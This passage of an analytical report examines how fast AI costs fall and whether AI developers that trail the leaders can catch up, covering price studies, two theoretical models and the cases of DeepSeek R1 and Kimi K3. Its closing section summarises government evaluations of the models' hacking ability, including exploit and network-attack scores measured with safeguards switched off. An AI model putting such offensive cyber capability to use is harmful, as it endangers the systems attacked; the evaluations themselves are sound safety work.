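| All models that offered the best value | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, hardware prices removed | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The remaining fall of about threefold a year comes from algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the network for each token. This rate happens to match the older estimate for pre-training compute, but it measures the operations needed to run a model rather than train one. The two are related because a smaller model of equal skill takes fewer operations both to train and to run.

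The threefold figure is less precise than it looks. Restricting the sample to open-weight models lowers the yearly fall by a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME, so it is unclear how much competition contributes. The result also applies only to models that offered the best value when they came out. Across all open-weight models with GPQA Diamond scores, the price of a given score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The researchers think prices fell more slowly outside the best-value group because developers pursued other goals, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test.

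### The best scores got more expensive

While known capabilities became cheaper, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. By late 2025, running some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

Both trends can hold at once. In an example from the paper, the price of computation falls tenfold, but raising the score by one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

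Roughly half of the improvement in scores that Gundlach and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond was associated with more expensive runs. The scores of the best-value models rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 when the researchers held the cost of a run constant. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

That share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Holding cost constant lowered the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on the mock AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning raised scores on these two benchmarks without directly making the models more expensive to run. Even on GPQA Diamond, the result depends on which models the regression includes. Among the seven that set new records, the yearly gain was 1.00 with or without the control for cost, but seven models are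 too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for the longest tasks that a model could complete in more than half of attempts while costing no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost. It measured a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. With caps ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost, that length still doubled about every three months. Spending more at run time has helped on some tests, but it doesn't explain most of the recent progress.

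### Price per token and price per task

Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall were far higher, partly because they measured the price per token. Using price data up to February 2025, Epoch AI identified the cheapest model available at each date that could reach a given score on one of six benchmarks, then fitted a trend to the price per million tokens. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024.

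Excluding prices from before 2024 raised the median price decline to 200-fold. But some of the steepest trends cover short periods. The trend for matching Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released within eight months.

Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they generate so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs one cent. If a newer reasoning model costs only $2 per million tokens but uses 8,000 tokens on the same question, its answer costs 1.6 cents. The answer costs 60% more even though the price per token is 80% lower.

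The distinction mattered less among the models that Epoch AI did include. Epoch compared the two measures for six trends, and the largest difference was in a trend where the price fell 400-fold a year per token but 200-fold a year per benchmark run.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much slower fall using the kind of price index economists use for computers. The index combines 21,024 posted prices with capability estimates based on 4,605 benchmark scores. It tracks how the price of a given capability changes across all the models on sale, whereas Epoch AI followed only the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The fall ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold when Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates differently or left out six benchmarks whose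 questions may have leaked into training data.

Averaging explains only part of the difference. Even the lowest price among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on where he set the threshold. The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. Half of the index's total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. A yearly rate calculated from so few launches is a weak basis for a forecast.

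Zhu's results don't show whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. An index starting in April 2025 rose by 0.31 a year in logarithms, and one starting in September 2025 rose by 0.79, but a third, starting in March 2026, fell by 0.48. All three confidence intervals include zero. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the first version of the paper for this reason.

The token counts are the weak point, because Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months.

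*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Roodman (2026) with Luke Emberson, has better data on this point. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, using any model and any amount of reasoning. That cost fell 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. From April 2025 to July 2026, 87 models in the report were the cheapest for some score. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of them, so they can't confirm or refute the estimate.

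| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score, without reasoning models | Up to February 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run on the best-value models | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | From 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
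| Zhu | Tokens, averaged over all models on sale | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| Zhu | Completed tasks | April 2025 – July 2026 | No clear trend |

How fast prices fall for a buyer depends largely on whether they switch models. The posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. A buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model sees a decline closer to Roodman's 13-fold figure, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

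### Cheap copies of old capabilities

In January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 a question (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about as well for $0.0004 a question, a drop of roughly 725-fold (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

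Prices fall fastest while a capability is new. The Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the Epoch AI study's finding that the cost of a new record score falls about 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. The study suggests that a developer can charge extra while nobody else offers the capability, until competition and better engineering bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall comes from the developer losing its lead, and its power to charge a premium fades within months.

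Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that large profits are hard to imagine when even a superior model gives only a brief advantage. Tabarrok is less worried for the leaders. Their newer models are also becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance, so he thinks open-weight rivals threaten them less than it appears.

Luna is evidence for his view, because OpenAI used it to undercut the price of its own earlier model. But in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best value available at each price and found that open-weight models led across most of the low and middle range of scores on GPQA Diamond. Closed models led mainly at the highest scores. A leader can stay competitive in old capabilities, but it has to compete on price.

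### New capabilities that need many chips

At the frontier, the relevant compute lead is the ratio of all the chips each developer can use to run its models. Suppose the leader has 16 times as many chips as the follower and handles the same number of tasks, so it can use 16 times as much computation on each. If the cost of the resulting capability falls 13-fold a year, the follower can afford it on the same budget after 13 months. If the cost keeps falling at the faster rate typical of new capabilities, the follower can afford it after about eight months.

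Those figures assume that the follower can buy as much computation as it can pay for. A developer that can't get more or better chips doesn't benefit from falling hardware prices or thinner margins at other companies. It benefits only as the capability takes fewer operations to run, and if that number falls threefold a year, it would wait 30 months. The price series therefore make a lead look shorter than it would be against a rival short of chips.

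Sometimes the price falls much faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.10 to run reached about the same score on the mock AIME as models costing $1.00 had three months earlier. They estimated that the price fell 11.7-fold a year on the same benchmark, and at that rate a tenfold drop would take 11 months. The three-month drop probably reflects a burst of progress in mathematics more than a rate that followers can count on.

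The philosopher Toby Ord expects the growing use of computation at run time to be a lasting economic burden. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays to run the model for every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden might not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. That is a good answer for a fixed capability level, but it is less reassuring for a follower trying to match the newest one, because the cost of achieving the best scores has been rising.

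Expensive runs could also slow the follower's research. Gundlach and colleagues expect a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning to become more expensive as benchmark runs do. A developer with more chips can run more attempts and test more changes in the same time, so the chips that let it offer the newest capability first would also help it train the next one.

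## Who gains when training gets cheaper: two models

Cheaper training lets a follower afford last year's capability, but it also lets the leader build something better for the same money. Two theoretical models differ on which effect matters more. Pilz and colleagues expect big spenders to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as old ones spread. Researchers at MIT expect "meek models", AI models trained on small budgets, to end up almost as good as the best.

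### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues write the two steps of training, from dollars spent (i) to operations (b) and from operations to performance (p), as two functions, f_h for hardware and f_a for algorithms:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), hence **p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)**

Compute investment efficiency, written f_c, relates spending on training to model performance. On a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the curve shifts up and to the left every year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The leftward shift is the access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, because the same budget buys a better model.

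The cost of training the ImageNet classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year, which illustrates the access effect. A developer spending $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a better classifier, but by seven percentage points at most, because accuracy was already 93%. Language models had far more room to improve. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023, OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4.

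To show how a capability spreads, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, all waiting for the same "Capability X". Their example has no numbers, so suppose X costs $400 million to train today and the cost falls fourfold a year. The large investor, with $100 million, reaches X after one year, the company, with $6.25 million, after three, and the individual, with about $1,500, after nine. By then the large investor's $100 million buys about 65,000 times the effective compute that X requires.

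The example simplifies by assuming that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers use only models they trained themselves. It also does not establish the slope of the curve. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the idea, not to fit data, so the model shows who will be ahead but not by how much.

### When a better model is worth more

The leader's advantage matters only if the extra performance is useful. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Usefulness can also level off while the technical score keeps rising. If a voice-controlled device responds to a fixed set of commands, training it to recognize rarer words won't make it more useful. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect adds little to its advantage, while the access effect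 keeps bringing followers closer.

The opposite happens in markets where only the best model is profitable. A trading program that reacts slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues expect something similar in law, where one side's argument has to beat the other's, and in entertainment, where companies compete for limited attention. In these markets, a very small lead in performance may be as valuable as a large one.

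A leader can also stay dominant after it loses its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so switching to an equally good rival is inconvenient. Early profits can pay for expansion that brings economies of scale. And a company with more chips can run more copies of its model, or run them faster, even if each copy is no better than a competitor's.

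Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, think leaders may push the frontier forward faster than poorer groups can catch up, but they call it "far from clear" how competition between developers will develop. Their caution seems right, since the outcome depends on how much each further improvement is worth, which their model leaves open.

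### The meek models argument

The MIT paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fills in the slope. It uses a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs, which relates training compute C to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. The argument depends on these diminishing returns to compute.

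Consider a leader with 16 times the follower's training compute, first in small runs and then in runs a million times larger.

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 2.550 | 2.253 | 0.297 |
| 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.800 | 1.765 | 0.035 |

The same 16-fold advantage produces less than an eighth as large a difference in loss at the higher level. The MIT paper illustrates this with the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. That amount is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, or nine tokens for the small models and 76 for the large ones. The large models are harder to tell apart, but 76 tokens is still only a short paragraph.

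The paper then lets the leader's advantage grow. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 operations. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year on a constant budget. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, for a total of 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is:

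ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them does too. But it rises first, because the leader improves sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak, where g_s is the shared growth of 3.9 and g_i is the growth of the leader's spending:

t = ln[ln(g_s × g_i) / ln g_s] / (0.155 × ln g_i) ≈ 3.3 years

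This formula doesn't depend on the size of the starting budget, only on how long ago that budget was enough to train the best model in the world. The paper puts that date at 2017 for a $1,000 budget, so the leader's advantage over it would have peaked around 2020. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the advantage over that budget would have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. An older scaling law with weaker returns to compute puts the peak about ten years after the start instead of three, so the dates are much less certain than the shape of the curve.

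### A shrinking difference and a lengthening lead

In the gap formula, the time a follower needs to catch up depends only on the compute ratio and the growth rate, so a smaller difference in loss doesn't shorten it. In the 16-fold example, a follower whose effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year needs 24 months to match the leader's run, whether the runs are small or large.

In the MIT scenario, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's keeps growing. The follower's effective compute takes a year to grow as much as the leader's grew in just over six months. The follower's lag in capability therefore grows by nearly six months every year, even as the losses converge.

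| Years after the start | Leader's budget relative to follower's | Difference in loss | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 19 months |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 58 months |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 116 months |

The last row only illustrates the mathematics, since a leader that started with $1,000 would by then be spending over $100 trillion on a training run.

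If loss is a good guide to what people want from a model, the MIT argument suggests that being years ahead may eventually matter little. It gives no reason to expect the lead itself to be shorter.

### Is a small difference in loss a small difference in ability?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* tests this first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the two developers' models start with similar scores, draw apart and then converge near the top. The paper also considers tasks that require several correct answers in a row. A model that answers one question correctly with probability 0.8 gets five in a row only about a third of the time. The leader keeps its advantage for longer on these tasks, because a model that is nearly perfect on single questions can still fail over many steps.

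The same MIT group published the most thorough challenge to the argument a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. Any score with an upper limit is "meek", meaning that the difference between leader and follower eventually vanishes. This happens because both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same maximum.

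Most measures without an upper limit are "mighty", meaning that a difference remains. For a well-behaved unbounded measure, the difference vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which rises by just 18% as C goes from 10^20 to 10^40 operations. The leader therefore keeps an advantage on almost any unbounded measure that improves noticeably with compute.

The same skill can often be given both a meek and a mighty measure. Suppose answering a question takes T tokens and the model has to get all of them right. If L is now the reducible part of the loss, the chance of success is about e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is about L × T. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving L, which takes roughly 90 times as much compute. The success rate is a meek measure because it can't exceed 100%, while the number of times a developer can halve the error rate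 is a mighty measure because it has no limit.

In the 16-fold example, the leader's reducible loss is 35% lower than the follower's in both small and large runs. By this approximation, its models make about a third fewer errors. If one error ruins a long task, the leader's models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. When the follower's models can complete tasks that take ten minutes, the leader's can complete tasks that take 15, and when the follower's reach ten hours, the leader's reach 15. The difference grows from five minutes to five hours, although the ratio stays the same.

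The derivation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes could do much longer tasks than its error rate implies, and a leader that is better at training models to do this might gain more than the formula gives. The general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. Customers who check a coding agent's work every few hours will stop noticing the difference between two good models, but those who want to leave the agent alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the better one.

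Fogelson and colleagues illustrated this with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks AI models can complete. They compared the leaders with an imaginary developer that kept GPT-4's training budget from March 2023 onwards. With their constants, the leaders' advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below three points by 2033. On four-hour tasks, it peaks higher and later, at about 47 points around the start of 2028. The leaders' advantage in the length of task a model can complete half the time never stops growing.

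Those dates are illustrative, as Fogelson and colleagues say. They assumed that task length doubles every seven months, much slower than the three-month doubling that Redwood Research found in its cost-limited comparison. A shorter doubling time would bring the peaks forward, but the advantage would still disappear on short tasks before long ones.

### Thresholds

Some abilities are useful only above a threshold of performance. Small language models struggle to write coherent sentences, for example, and a model must perform better than that to power a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues expect a large investor to face little or no competition just after its model crosses such a threshold.

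A small difference in loss can give the leader a temporary monopoly. In the high-compute example, the leader's loss is 1.765 and the follower's is 1.800, a difference of about 2%. If a valuable task becomes possible at a loss of 1.780, only the leader can do it at first. The follower needs about four times its current effective compute, which takes 12 or 13 months if effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year.

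Fogelson and colleagues at MIT reply that the follower still crosses the threshold, and that in many cases nobody needs to go much beyond it. Their examples are dangerous capabilities such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through steps towards a biological weapon. Once a model can do these things reliably, being better at them may add little to the harm, so the main concern is that many developers will eventually have access to them. They accept that other parts of the danger keep growing as models improve, including how many targets an attacker can reach and how well the attacker adapts to defenders.

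The two groups largely agree that the leader crosses each capability threshold first and others follow. They disagree about whether new and valuable thresholds will keep appearing. If they do, the leader moves from one temporary monopoly to the next. Once the leader has crossed the last important one, though, followers need only time to catch up.

The original MIT argument, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, attributes convergence to the limits of human text, since only so many abilities help a language model predict it. The paper acknowledges that its model may not hold when developers use reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach skills that go beyond imitating people. It also excludes competitive games, in which an opponent looks for situations the other side handles badly. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the first exception covers much of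 what they do and weakens the argument.

Chess is a useful check on both views. Engines keep getting stronger with more compute, and that strength still helps in matches against other engines. But an engine on a cheap phone can beat the human world champion, so for anyone who only wants to beat people, engines that run on little compute have long been as useful as the strongest ones.

### Budgets that grow at different rates

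The simple version of the Pilz model holds everyone's budget constant, which overstates how well the follower does. Investment in training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that growing investment widens the leader's advantage, at least for now, although no company can raise its spending exponentially for long.

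The MIT model already gives the leader a growing budget, so this objection doesn't affect its long-run result. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* finds that the difference in loss changes little if the leader stops raising its spending after five years. The lead in months changes a lot, though. The leader would have 580 times the follower's budget by then, and it would stay about 56 months ahead instead of pulling further away every year.

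The assumption that the follower has a constant budget may well hold for a university group or a hobbyist, but it does not hold for a company trying to overtake OpenAI, and such companies matter most to this question. If a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute raises its spending as fast as the leader does, it stays about 13 months behind, and the difference in loss between them shrinks faster than in the MIT scenario. The meek models argument therefore applies more to when a capability reaches people with little money than to the race between large developers.

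Fogelson and colleagues point out that exponential growth in the leader's spending makes sense only if revenue grows quickly enough to pay for it, as it had when they wrote. As long as customers value improvements, spending gives the leader a lasting advantage and a reason to continue. If customers stop caring, the leader loses the money for larger training runs, and the ratio of its compute to its rivals' shrinks too. Neither model includes the rebound effect, in which cheaper AI may raise total spending by increasing use.

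### AI that speeds up AI research

Both models assume that better algorithms reach everyone. Pilz and colleagues note in the longer version of their paper that this assumption could fail if AI becomes good enough to improve hardware and algorithms itself. The leader could then run more and better automated researchers than anyone else and keep their discoveries to itself.

This enters the gap formula through S, the efficiency of the leader's private methods relative to the follower's. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and automated research doubles the leader's private advantage every year. After three years the effective ratio is 16 × 8, or 128. If the follower still improves 3.9-fold a year, the lead has grown from 24 months to 43. Because better models do better research, this advantage can compound, unlike extra spending on a training run.

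Fogelson and colleagues reply that secret methods slow the follower without stopping it, as long as some progress is shared. On a bounded measure, this is true however fast the leader moves, because the follower's score still rises towards the maximum. Similarly, they argue that scale-dependent innovations act like an increase in the leader's growth rate and don't change the long-run result.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it is weak comfort over the period that matters. Suppose the follower eventually reaches 99% on a test that the leader passed ten years earlier. A decade of better research tools could have given the leader products, weapons or control of markets that the test never measured. The follower's best hope is that the leader sells access to its models, so that rivals can use them for research too. Pilz and colleagues list such access as a separate way for capabilities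 to spread, in which the developer controls who gets it.

### What the data show so far

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* tests for convergence using scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. By May 2025, the score gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk considerably. But this gap reflects what customers can afford to run, not what a developer with a small budget can train, and a cheap model may have learned from an expensive one.

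For training, the paper had to use parameter count as a rough proxy for compute. By that measure, the performance gap between large and small models stayed constant or grew. A growing gap is consistent with the training model, which predicts that the advantage over seven-billion-parameter systems will peak around 2027. But the gap in MMLU-Pro scores was largest in 2023–2024, earlier than predicted. The paper reasonably calls its evidence inconclusive.

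The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy wrote in *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, that the biggest advantages from huge budgets "may have already arrived". Fogelson and colleagues were less confident six months later, warning that leaders may pull ahead in the near term even on measures that eventually converge, and that this period could be long.

Mertens and colleagues found support for both effects in a study of 809 models, which shares an author with the meek models paper. Consistent with the access effect, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers over the study period. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. At the frontier, meanwhile, the best model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, and the share of its score that they attribute to compute rose from 77% to 88%.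 They concluded that developers without access to ever more compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

Their estimates also show how one result can support either side. As scores rise, the leader's advantage shrinks in percentage points but grows when measured by the percentage reduction in errors. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If a follower scores 50%, a leader with 16 times the compute scores about 72%, which is 22 points higher and means 44% fewer errors. If the follower scores 90%, the leader scores about 96%, which is six points higher and means 59% fewer errors.

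### Observations that would tell the models apart

Both models predict falling costs, so falling costs can't show which is right. A narrowing gap on an old benchmark can't either, because scores with a maximum must eventually converge. A better test would compare the best AI system that a fixed sum can train each year with the best one anywhere, on tasks where neither scores close to the maximum. It should report error rates and the length of tasks completed as well as percentage scores.

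Under the MIT scaling law, the difference in loss in that comparison should peak a few years after the chosen sum was enough to train the best model, and then fall. If it kept growing well past that point, the returns to compute would be diminishing more slowly than the paper assumes, or the leader's private methods would be offsetting the diminishing returns. If the losses converged while the leader's models still completed much longer tasks, the scaling law would be right but loss would be a poor guide to ability.

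The prices people pay would show which measure matters to them. Suppose a follower matches the leader's year-old model at a tenth of the price. If most customers for a task switch to it and never return, the task has a practical ceiling beyond which they won't pay for improvement. If they keep paying extra for each new model, further improvement is still valuable and the performance effect is protecting the leader. This is why Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how revenue grows with investment in compute. The answer will probably differ between tasks such as customer service and drug discovery, so a single industry-wide figure could hide both patterns.

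## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: what it costs to follow

A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader and at lower cost, helped by what the leader has shown or released. The best-known examples are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, which announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both had much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, and after each release commentators declared the American lead over.

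### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a conventional language model it had released a month earlier. According to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the company claimed to have trained its model for $6 million while American companies were spending tens of millions. The claim shook the stock market.

The figure covers only V3's final training run. That run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $5.6 million. The blog amistrongeryet reported a similar figure of $5.5 million in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, but warned that the full cost was much higher.

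Salaries alone probably cost more than the run. DeepSeek reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts a junior researcher's pay there at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At junior salaries, the payroll would be $10 million to $30 million a year, roughly two to five times the cost of the run.

Experiments and failed runs also use chips. Most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and Epoch AI found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on them than on final training runs. DeepSeek's split is unknown, but if it spent three dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run, its total bill for chips would be $22 million.

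The rental price also leaves out the cost of having a cluster. Using 2.788 million chip-hours in two months takes about 1,900 chips running continuously, and a company that owns them also pays for them when they are idle.

Someone who already had DeepSeek's methods, data and working code would pay roughly $6 million to repeat its training run. That figure is reasonable for comparing training runs, but it is a poor guide to what a new company would have to spend to do what DeepSeek did.

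The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost an extra sum in the low millions of dollars, possibly as much as $10 million. amistrongeryet guessed that OpenAI had spent at least ten times as much as DeepSeek to develop o1, the reasoning model that R1 imitated, because OpenAI had worked on the idea for years. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

### Four months from o1 to R1

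R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1 in mid-September 2024, and only about a month after the full version of o1 was released in December. Mowshowitz called R1 "a notch below o1" and placed it further behind the more expensive o1 Pro.

Four months is the time between two public events, and both companies had started work earlier. Rumours of OpenAI's project had circulated under the names "Q*" and "Strawberry" long before the announcement. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when work on R1 began, but amistrongeryet thinks the company probably didn't start seriously until it had seen o1. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a developer with plenty of compute could catch up in much less than four months.

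R1 arrived sooner than the gap formula implies. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1, ten times as much. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should take 11 months to catch up.

Much of the discrepancy disappears if the count starts with the model underneath o1. In making its guess, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. If so, OpenAI had already used most of the compute behind o1 by May 2024, when it released GPT-4o, and DeepSeek released V3 seven months later. The reasoning training was new and valuable, but a developer with a good enough base model could copy it with little compute. A lead in a technique that needs little compute can therefore be much shorter than the difference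 in compute implies.

DeepSeek later fell further behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Meta used 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months before V3. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the five-month gap explains only a 1.6-fold difference. If it falls 16-fold a year, the median rate in Scher's data, the gap explains a 3.2-fold difference. By this comparison, V3 was between 3.5 and seven times as efficient as expected from these rates.

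But Llama 3.1 405B is a flattering baseline for DeepSeek, since Scher's critic singled out the Llama model as one of two wasteful ones. Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of operations. The H100 is the more powerful chip, which favours DeepSeek in the comparison, while DeepSeek's lower-precision arithmetic let it do more in each hour.

The result is less dramatic with GPT-4 as the baseline. OpenAI released it 21 months before V3, and at a threefold fall per year, the compute needed to match it would have dropped about sevenfold. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times Epoch AI's figure for R1, which includes V3. DeepSeek therefore used slightly more compute than the trend implied for matching GPT-4, but V3 was probably the better model in most ways. Depending on the baseline, V3 was anywhere from roughly on trend to seven times ahead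 of it. The lower end seems more plausible, because the larger figure depends on a single inefficient competitor.

### How the claims about Kimi K3 held up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was typical of the first reactions. The blogger Alberto put the remaining gap at "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days" in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, until early 2027.

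Moonshot AI claimed less for K3 than its admirers did. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and has a "noticeable gap in user experience". On the 35 benchmarks reported there, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

The choice of benchmarks helped. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks cover vision or agent tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps). None of the 35 test cyber skills or very long inputs, and few involve serious mathematics.

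Epoch AI soon tested K3 independently on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. The Decoder reported that K3 scored less than half as much as the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking.

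| Test | Reported by | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page coding, rated by human voters | The Decoder | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Moonshot AI | 67.5 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| HLE, hard expert questions without tools | Moonshot AI | 43.5 | 53.3 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The Decoder | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | UK AISI and CAISI | 17 | 28.5 |
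| Software flaws exploited to run any code | UK AISI and CAISI | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The last row comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses, because that lets the attacker take over the target. K3 often got part of the way there and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

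K3 completed the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The leading models are no longer the only ones that can carry out this attack, but they are much more reliable at it. The evaluation was small, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards.

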